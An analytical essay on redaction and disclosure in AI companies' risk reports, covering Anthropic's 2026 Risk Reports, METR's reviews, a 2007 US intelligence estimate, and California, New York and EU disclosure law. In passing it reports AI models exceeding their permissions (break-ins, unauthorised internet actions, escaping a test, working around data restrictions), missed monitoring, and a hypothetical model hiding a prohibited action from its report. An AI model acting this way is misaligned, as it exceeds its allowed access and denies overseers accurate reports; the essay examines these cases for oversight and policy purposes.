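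Since July, Anthropic has had to disclose that each redaction exists. It also aims to justify each one briefly, though it warns that many justifications will be very general. Even a one-word reason, such as "safety" or "commercial", would help readers decide how much to trust a redaction. The first *Risk Report* (February 2026) has a contents entry that reads only "[Appendix redacted]", so readers know that an appendix is missing but not what it was about.

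#### When a report is "significantly redacted"

Anthropic calls a report "significantly redacted" if it omits so much information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important that someone with only the public version "could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with our conclusions". This definition implies that Anthropic expects to publish its conclusions even when it has to withhold the evidence readers would need to assess them.

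Anthropic must get an outside review only if a report is significantly redacted and covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. Roughly, a model crosses that threshold if it could replace all the company's researchers and research engineers, or would help to double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic concluded in August that its models had not crossed the threshold, so it could have heavily redacted that month's report without needing an outside review.

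At least 200 employees also see the full report and can object if the public version leaves out too much. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees who help choose Anthropic's board, can demand an outside review at any time. In a compulsory review, Anthropic may redact only what it must to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. The reviewers then comment publicly on whether the redactions are reasonable.

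### From "very low" to "low"

In February, Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by its own models "very low but not negligible". It gave the same rating to the risk that people with limited resources would use its models to obtain known types of chemical or biological weapons. It rated the risk from automated research "very low" and the risk from novel weapons "low", with "substantial uncertainty".

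In its next report, published on 14 August, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). This category covers the danger that a model working inside a powerful organisation deliberately does lasting damage, for example by falsifying safety research.

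Anthropic said the increase reflected recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes two sets of incidents. The company disclosed the first set on 30 July, which consisted of three break-ins by Claude models that had internet access because of a mistake in another organisation's test environment. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported the second set, a series of unauthorised actions that Claude Mythos 5 took on the internet after the institute had deliberately connected it.

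Both disclosures were public before the rating changed, so a spy had little reason to suspect that a secret discovery had prompted the change. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic wrote that its arguments "likely still support" the old rating. The company raised the rating because it had become less certain.

#### How much the words mean

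Anthropic hasn't strictly defined the difference between "very low", "low" and "medium", as thezvi (2026) complains in *Anthropic Risk Report*. He would have been inclined to choose "medium". Anthropic itself has also confused two of the ratings. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of the document describing Mythos 5, which had called the alignment risk "low" although the main text called it "very low". Seven weeks later, the company decided that "low" was right.

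The argument behind the August rating is easier to examine. Anthropic divides misalignment into three kinds: the kind it already knows about, unknown misalignment that affects a model's behaviour in many situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular ones. The risk from each kind is

chance that it exists × harm it would cause × share of the harm that safeguards would miss

Anthropic adds the three results together. It mostly uses words such as "unlikely" and "somewhat likely" instead of numbers, so readers can't do the multiplication, but they can still check the logic without the redacted evidence. For example, Anthropic rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment "low" and left it out of the rest of the analysis. As thezvi points out, the total can't be smaller than one of its parts, so the overall rating couldn't have been "very low".

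thezvi also doubted Anthropic's claim that it would notice if a model started misbehaving. In one set of tests, models had unintended internet access on 141,006 occasions, and Anthropic didn't notice until OpenAI's disclosures prompted it to look back through its records.

### A low rating now and a high estimate for the decade

Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% is compatible with a "low" rating, since he was mainly worried about systems nobody has built yet. The August misalignment rating covers only the models Anthropic had at the time, including one it did not plan to release. It still partly accounts for future risk, because a misaligned model could corrupt the training of its successors.

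Suppose, with invented figures, that the risk of catastrophe is 0.1% a year for four years. Someone then builds a far more capable system, and the risk rises to 2% a year for the next six. The chance of catastrophe over the whole decade is

1 − 0.999^4 × 0.98^6 ≈ 12%

A company could honestly rate the risk "low" in each of the first four years even if its researchers put the ten-year risk above 10%. The ten-year estimate also includes disasters caused by other companies. In February, Anthropic considered industry-wide risk, but only by assuming that every developer had models and practices similar to its own.

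The policy requires Anthropic to describe how it will monitor future risks, but not to forecast how large they will be. thezvi would have liked such a forecast, though he accepted that the report was already long. An overall estimate from the company's leaders would therefore give the public information that the risk rating doesn't.

#### Numbers that Anthropic has published

Anthropic published probability estimates for novel biological and chemical weapons. According to thezvi, it put the chance that a given hostile group would try to develop such a weapon at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt would produce something much worse than covid at 1% to 10%, and the chance that someone would then use it or release it by accident at 5% to 20% per decade.

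For one group, multiplying the lowest figures gives a chance of 1 in 200,000, and multiplying the highest gives 1 in 500. The combined range thezvi reports, 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, is what ten such groups would give.

thezvi thought several of the figures were too low. A large country that expected to succeed would be much more likely to try, he argued, and the chance of success should depend on how much AI helps. The percentages let him say exactly where he disagreed, which he couldn't have done with the word "low". They don't help anyone make a weapon. Anthropic evidently did not consider a probability of mass death too dangerous to print, even when it concerned a particular type of weapon.

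The August report also contained information more useful to competitors. Anthropic disclosed that it had an unreleased system, "Model 2", which was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. On a test of diagnosing problems that Anthropic's researchers had already solved, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 50.3%. A rival could use those scores to judge how far behind it was.

### The incident that Anthropic redacted completely

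The August report omits one serious failure and describes another in detail. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that stop Claude from helping people make biological weapons did not run on conversations with the contractors who rate and test the models. About 50,000 people had access, and they exchanged around 133 million messages with the models. In a footnote, Anthropic admitted that a malicious person could probably have got one of these jobs.

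Another model searched the conversations for Anthropic and flagged 1,197 as high-risk. Most came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the models' defences. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic could safely publish this because the gap had closed in April, much as a software company can describe a flaw after fixing it.

Because of the discovery, Anthropic also now thinks the biological risk in February was "low", not the "very low" it reported, since it had overlooked the contractors. Outside readers couldn't have corrected the February rating even with every redaction removed, because Anthropic didn't know about the problem either. The company thinks the discovery makes it more likely that there are similar gaps it hasn't found.

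Readers know about the other failure mainly because Claude reported it. Anthropic gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misalignment section misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything. In a review finished after 24 minutes, Claude called the section candid and largely faithful, but said that one part was more reassuring than the full record justified and that a system for keeping certain material out of the training data had failed repeatedly.

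According to The Next Web, Claude's third criticism was that Anthropic had completely redacted one of the incidents most informative about the model's alignment. Claude thought the company could have published an abstracted account, and wrote that "the public record is poorer for its absence".

Anthropic published the review and called the criticisms fair. It said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail with more time, but it apparently did not say this about the redacted incident.

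Claude's opinion deserves some weight because it had read the redacted text and criticised its own developer. But as Claude acknowledged, it was a Claude model reviewing an assessment of Claude models, and 24 minutes is not long for checking a company's records. It may also have misjudged the importance of a contract or legal restriction.

An abstracted account might have resembled this invented example: "During internal use, a model took an action that its instructions prohibited and left it out of its report to the user. Our monitoring missed this for nine days. We have changed the monitoring and are checking older records." This would show why the incident mattered without explaining how to evade the monitoring. If Claude was right that a similar account was possible, the full redaction fails the third test, because the public could have had what it needed without the dangerous details.

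thezvi was pleasantly surprised by how many embarrassing mistakes Anthropic had disclosed, but worried that the hidden incident might be worse. Nobody can settle this from outside, and the suspicion is itself a cost of removing an incident completely.

METR, an outside organisation, has since reviewed the section. It published the review in October as Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or stop its publication, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. The reviewers expect different terms in future because Anthropic has announced a plan to give independent evaluators more access.

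Members of Congress have also asked for missing information. In a letter about the break-ins Anthropic disclosed on 30 July, the office of Rep. Casar, a Texas Democrat, asked whether anyone had noticed unusual activity in the test environments before 23 July, whether anyone had kept network logs, and who was supposed to check them. The logs might contain hazardous detail, but Anthropic could answer these questions with a yes or no and the name of a team.

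### METR's review of the February report

METR had already studied one part of the February report much more closely. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined the claim that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 couldn't yet do the work of the company's entry-level researchers. Most of Anthropic's tests of independent work had become too easy for the model to be informative, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

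#### What METR saw

Anthropic gave METR the survey questions, summaries of its follow-up conversations with employees, an internal review of the report and some results from monitoring the pace of its research. From an earlier review, METR also had the text of five redacted passages and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions.

Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any redactions in this section. METR noted that the argument depended heavily on nonpublic evidence, such as internal tests and the survey, but didn't assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

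This exposes a weakness in the policy's rule about disclosing redactions. A company has to disclose that it blacked out a paragraph, but not that it summarised an internal survey in one sentence and never included the questions, even though readers may be missing just as much.

#### Why the evidence was inadequate

The most important survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The most sceptical answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance of less than 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 40% and one who thought it was 0.1% would both have chosen that answer. Even if all 16 employees had chosen it, the survey couldn't have shown that the risk was very low.

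METR found other problems:

- The survey's title and introduction told employees that Anthropic would use the answers to help rule out a dangerous level of capability.
- Five employees initially gave more worrying answers. Anthropic contacted them to clarify, but did not do the same with employees who had given reassuring answers.
- Anthropic reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question.
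- AI might speed up research dramatically before it could replace every researcher, and the argument didn't allow for this.

METR treated the missing answer as a significant problem in its original review. It dropped the point from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and in the months since the model's release nobody had credibly reported that it was automating a whole field of research. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report.

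METR had seen much of the private evidence and complained chiefly that it didn't support such a confident verdict, so secrecy wasn't the main problem. METR's remedies included an answer option for "less than 1%", neutral wording, more participants and other measures of progress, such as how efficiently Anthropic's training methods used computing power. None of its remedies would have required Anthropic to publish anything dangerous.

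The review also came late. METR started on 6 March and sent Anthropic its final versions on 27 April. By then Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, a much more capable model that the review didn't cover. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, as it could with the October review. It didn't, but METR wants future agreements to let the company only redact sensitive information. A veto makes the published reviews less reassuring, because outsiders may never hear about the ones a company blocks.

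### The 2007 intelligence estimate on Iran

US intelligence agencies have long experience separating conclusions from evidence. A National Intelligence Estimate sets out their joint view of an important question and begins with a few pages of "key judgments". On 3 December 2007 the government released the key judgments of *Iran: Nuclear Intentions and Capabilities* and kept the rest secret.

The agencies judged "with high confidence" that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in the autumn of 2003. They had moderate confidence that it had not restarted the programme by mid-2007. This was a major change from 2005, when they had been highly confident that Iran was determined to build nuclear weapons.

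In the released pages, high confidence meant good information, or a question that allowed a solid judgment, but not certainty. The pages also recorded a disagreement, as the Department of Energy and the National Intelligence Council, which produces the estimates, had only moderate confidence that Iran had halted the entire programme. Readers could therefore see how strong the agencies thought their evidence was without seeing any of it.

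Anthropic's ratings are less precise. Since 2015, US intelligence agencies have had a standard scale on which "very unlikely" means a probability of 5% to 20%. That would be an alarmingly high risk of global catastrophe, so Anthropic presumably means something much smaller by "very low". It could remove the doubt by publishing a scale that gives the probability range for each rating.

#### The arguments against releasing it

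Mike McConnell, the director of national intelligence, had decided only weeks earlier that agencies should normally keep key judgments secret. He didn't want analysts to write with a public political fight in mind. Officials also commonly argue that a published judgment can help a foreign government work out what American spies know and how they know it.

The second argument had some force in this case. The agencies named the autumn of 2003, which showed Iranian officials that the Americans had learned about a secret decision and roughly when Iran had made it. The officials could then ask who had known about it at the time. An overall estimate of AI risk doesn't point to any particular secret.

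McConnell's worry about candour could apply to an AI company, since employees may soften a risk assessment if they expect journalists to read it. According to Claude's review, senior people at Anthropic disagreed about whether to raise the August rating. But Anthropic can publish its verdict, and even the fact that people disagreed, without naming anyone. A chief executive giving a personal estimate also has much less to fear from superiors than a junior analyst.

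The government released the judgments anyway. Donald Kerr, McConnell's deputy, said the agencies' view had changed so much since their earlier public statements that people needed an accurate account. President Bush wrote in his memoirs that he had also expected the findings to leak.

#### A definition in a footnote

The release caused trouble, mostly because of its wording. A footnote explained that "nuclear weapons program" meant designing weapons and secretly producing material for them. The term excluded the uranium enrichment that Iran had declared as civilian, which was continuing and could eventually supply material for a bomb. Many people concluded from the headlines that Iran was no longer a nuclear danger. Iran's president called the estimate a victory, and Bush complained that it had made military action much harder to justify.

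In February 2008 McConnell told a Senate committee that he would have presented the findings differently. He described weapons design, the work Iran had stopped, as probably the least significant part of the programme. The authors had expected the text to stay secret and had written it for officials who already knew about the enrichment.

A rating of "low" could mislead people in a similar way, since headlines can easily omit that Anthropic rated only its present models. The company could print this limit beside the rating without revealing any more evidence: "Low for the models we have now. We have not rated the models we expect to build."

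Members of Congress's intelligence committees could also check the Iran estimate, because they could read the classified version and question the agencies about the sources. The agencies couldn't veto their opinions. Anthropic's outside reviewers did not yet have that independence in 2026.

### What OpenAI and Google publish

OpenAI and Google also assess the dangers of their models, but their published verdicts are mostly about whether a model has reached a defined level of capability. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, sets "High" and "Critical" levels in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and a model that reaches one of them needs stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels", and the company reports whether a model has reached them.

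These classifications cover what a model might be able to do, but not how likely a catastrophe is once safeguards are in place, which is what Anthropic tries to rate. OpenAI used to publish something closer to Anthropic's ratings. Under the first version of its framework, it rated GPT-4o's overall risk as "medium" in 2024, but it dropped the "low" and "medium" levels in the 2025 revision.

Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* found no substantive analysis of loss-of-control risk in Google's report on Gemini 3.1. OpenAI has published a good deal of evidence about individual failures, including a full technical report on 26 August about its models' escape from a test. The Next Web found in August that no rival had published anything comparable to Anthropic's account of failures in its own safeguards.

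The companies' ratings are hard to compare because OpenAI rates a model's capability before it adds safeguards, while Anthropic rates the risk that remains afterwards. A model whose biological capability OpenAI calls "High" could have the same abilities and equally good safeguards as one whose biological risk Anthropic calls "low", even though OpenAI's model may seem far more dangerous.

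## What disclosure laws let companies redact

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires the largest AI developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, which they previously published only by choice. It also lets them redact parts of what they publish. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Center Forward (2026). New York has passed a very similar law, and the European Union has a code of practice that covers much of the same ground. All three address the dangers of particular models and don't mention a chief executive's opinion of AI as a whole, so whether they affect such an opinion depends on their wording.

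### What California counts as a catastrophic risk

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the law in full. The law covers "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Most of its duties apply to developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with such a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

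- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acts without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or to do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

Fifty casualties is a far lower threshold than the death of all humans, the outcome in Hubinger's estimate. But the definition is narrower in other ways. If people lost control of events gradually, through thousands of small decisions, there might be no single incident to count. The definition also excludes risk from information a model provides if people could get much the same information elsewhere, which is similar to the novelty test for withholding a recipe.

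### What the public sees

When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the role of outside evaluators. The law doesn't require a percentage or a rating scale.

Different rules apply to models that a company uses internally. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risk from internal use. The state's public records law doesn't cover these summaries. According to a bill analysis from the California Legislature, late amendments added this exemption and removed the internal assessments from the public disclosure requirements. The legislators' stated reason was that such documents may contain information that could threaten public safety.

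This exemption lets a company hide its overall judgment of the risk along with the details. A summary might contain one sentence rating the risk "medium" and three pages on how a model got around its monitoring, and the public has no right to see any of it. The details may well be hazardous to publish. The rating is much less hazardous, although rivals could learn something from it about an unreleased model. Companies can still publish the rating voluntarily, as Anthropic did when it included its unreleased Model 2 in its August report.

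### The grounds for redaction

In a document that SB 53 requires it to publish, a developer may redact what is "necessary" for one of five purposes:

- to protect its trade secrets
- to protect its cybersecurity
- to protect public safety
- to protect the national security of the United States
- to comply with federal or state law

Under SB 53, a developer that redacts a document must describe the "character and justification" of the redaction as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years. A private contract isn't one of the law's permitted reasons for redaction, although Anthropic's voluntary rules allow it as one. However, SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency.

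The developer decides which redactions are necessary. It doesn't have to send the unredacted text to anyone, though the state's attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to publish a compliant document. Legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company large enough to face it.

#### Whether the clause could cover an estimate

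A company normally doesn't need to redact its leader's estimate, because SB 53 doesn't require one. It can leave the number out without giving a reason.

Suppose a company wrote in its report, "Our chief executive sees a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe in the next ten years," and then blacked out the 12%. Public safety would be a weak justification, since an attacker can't use the figure. To claim it as a trade secret, the company would generally have to show that the figure was valuable because competitors didn't know it, which is hard to argue for a round number that mixes many causes. Securities rules on what a company may say before it sells shares might provide a legal ground, but one unrelated to whether the figure is hazardous. If the next sentence explained that secret biology tests had doubled the estimate, the company would have a better case for redacting that sentence, and it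 could still publish the 12%.

The clause doesn't distinguish between conclusions and evidence, so a company could also try to redact the result of a required assessment. It would have to explain why withholding a risk rating such as "high" was necessary for public safety. A summary that omitted the result would hardly satisfy the duty to publish a summary of results.

### False and misleading statements

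SB 53 also forbids a developer from making "materially false or misleading" claims about how much catastrophic risk its frontier models pose or how it manages that risk. The ban covers statements outside formal reports, so it could apply to what an executive says on the company's behalf in an interview. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

If a company's own assessment rated a model's risk "high" and its chief executive told a reporter that the model was perfectly safe, the company would probably have broken the law. The case is less clear if the executive privately put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25% and told the reporter 2%. The Supreme Court's reasoning in *Omnicare* suggests that the 2% would misstate the executive's belief. But it would be a statement about AI in general, including rivals' models and systems that nobody has built.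 SB 53's ban covers only statements about the company's own frontier models. The attorney general could argue that some of the 25% must come from those models, but would then have to show how much. Much of what Coxon accused executives of would therefore be hard to punish under SB 53, even if he was right.

An executive who honestly and reasonably estimates a 25% chance of catastrophe faces little legal risk under this ban, even if no catastrophe follows. Saying nothing is safer still, so lawyers worried about liability may recommend it.

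The law's whistleblower protection is similarly specific. It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside their company if they reasonably believe the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. Coxon worked on pretraining and posted his warning on X, so these provisions probably wouldn't have protected him. An employee who knew only that the boss privately thought the odds were 25% would also struggle to call that a specific danger.

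### New York and the European Union

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law firm Cooley says in *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) that the amended version closely tracks California's law. The text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same definition of catastrophic risk as California's law, the same ban on misleading statements and a nearly identical redaction clause.

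New York requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and its penalties are higher, at up to $3 million for a repeat violation. The reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and has long kept their ratings secret.

The EU's code relies more on officials. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers of the most advanced models can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. A company that follows the code gives a detailed safety report on each such model to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these companies. The company publishes a summary only as far as needed to assess or reduce the risk, and may remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

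| | California | New York | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the public sees | Summaries of assessments and results for released models | The same | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce the risk |
| What only officials see | Summaries for internal use, incident reports | The same | Detailed model reports, incident reports |
| Usual deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
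| Reasons for removing text | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | The same | Effective safeguards, sensitive commercial information |

In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the think tank CSIS notes that the EU also covers harms such as large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. This brings the EU's idea of risk closer to Amodei's phrase about things going "really, really badly". However, companies still assess risk one model at a time.

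#### Which rules are in force

Of the two state laws, only California's applied in December 2026. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU code is optional, and companies can show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Act's duties for these models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission was due to start enforcing them a year later.

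The US government has tried to replace the state laws. An executive order in December 2025 created a task force to challenge them in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national law that would override them. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would override the state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* adds that the draft would require large developers to disclose catastrophic risks, so some duty to publish would remain.

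Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by 26 October 2026, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois had joined California and New York in enacting a frontier AI law. According to CSIS, Illinois requires outside evaluation, while the other two states only require developers to disclose how much they used it. An outside evaluator could check whether a redaction was justified if the company shared the text it had removed.

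### What members of Congress asked Anthropic

Congress learned little through the state laws about the break-ins Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026. Most of California's definition of a critical safety incident requires a death, an injury or a full catastrophe. The rest covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Nobody was reported hurt in the break-ins, and Anthropic said at least one model had convinced itself it was in a simulation, so the company may not have had to report them.

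Representative Greg Casar and 21 other members of Congress therefore wrote to Amodei on 10 August, asking Anthropic to release its logs publicly and answer 17 questions (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). Reuters' *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that 29 members sent a similar letter to OpenAI. The members who wrote to Anthropic asked for facts about these incidents and others like them, not for Amodei's view of how likely a catastrophe was. Some of those facts are much safer to publish than others.

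| What the letter asked for | Who could probably see it safely |
|---|---|
| How often models had acted outside their permitted systems in the past year | The public |
| Whether anyone had warned Anthropic beforehand | The public |
| How many unknown software flaws the models had found, and whether they were fixed | The public, as totals |
| Which internal systems a compromised model could use to influence the training of later models | Officials and outside reviewers |
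| The full logs and the models' written reasoning | Officials and outside reviewers, with an edited version for the public |

Anthropic replied on 24 August. On 2 September, Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient because the company had not released the logs or fully answered most of the questions. He particularly objected that it had not said how many times its models had acted outside their permitted systems. Withholding that number is hard to justify on safety grounds, since a count alone would not help an attacker.

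Casar's demand for the logs is more difficult. Anthropic had said the safeguards on its public models would have prevented the incidents, and he objected that nobody outside the company could check this without the logs. But complete logs might show how the models broke into real organisations, some of which might still have the same weaknesses. Publishing them could give everyone the method, although only a few people needed to see the logs to check Anthropic's claim.

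### Giving the details to officials

Confidential reporting can resolve much of this conflict, and California already has most of the rules this needs. The state's Office of Emergency Services must restrict internal-use reports to staff who need the information. It can pass incident reports to the state legislature, the governor or the federal government after considering the risks to public safety and trade secrets. From 2027 it must also publish an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed.

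Anthropic could similarly have shown Casar's group the logs in a closed session and published an edited account. It could also have published a hash of the complete logs, as it does with its reports on software flaws, and released the logs once the affected organisations had fixed their systems.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) took a similar approach to some less serious cases. Claude had exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions on data. Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic didn't name the organisations and gave few details, partly to avoid exposing their vulnerabilities and partly at their request. It notified each agency and briefed the White House.

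Those briefings gave the agencies a chance to fix their websites, but Congress doesn't necessarily learn what the White House is told in a briefing. Members who write a letter can't compel an answer the way a committee with a subpoena can. Confidential reporting works only if the people responsible for oversight receive the reports.

An executive could use the same channel for any dangerous test results behind an overall estimate, and still publish the number.

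### Beliefs that no model assessment covers

A company can comply with all these rules and still tell the public little about what its leaders expect from AI. The state laws cover the developer's own models, so they don't require it to estimate the danger from competitors, from a race between countries or from systems nobody has started to build.

SB 53 encourages companies to disclose more than it requires and does not prevent them from adding a leader's estimate. New York's new office may consider additional publication requirements that would improve safety and transparency. It could ask companies to forecast the risks from the models they plan to build, a modest extension of their present assessments. Forcing executives to publish their personal beliefs would be a much bigger step and would probably face a challenge under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel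 speech.
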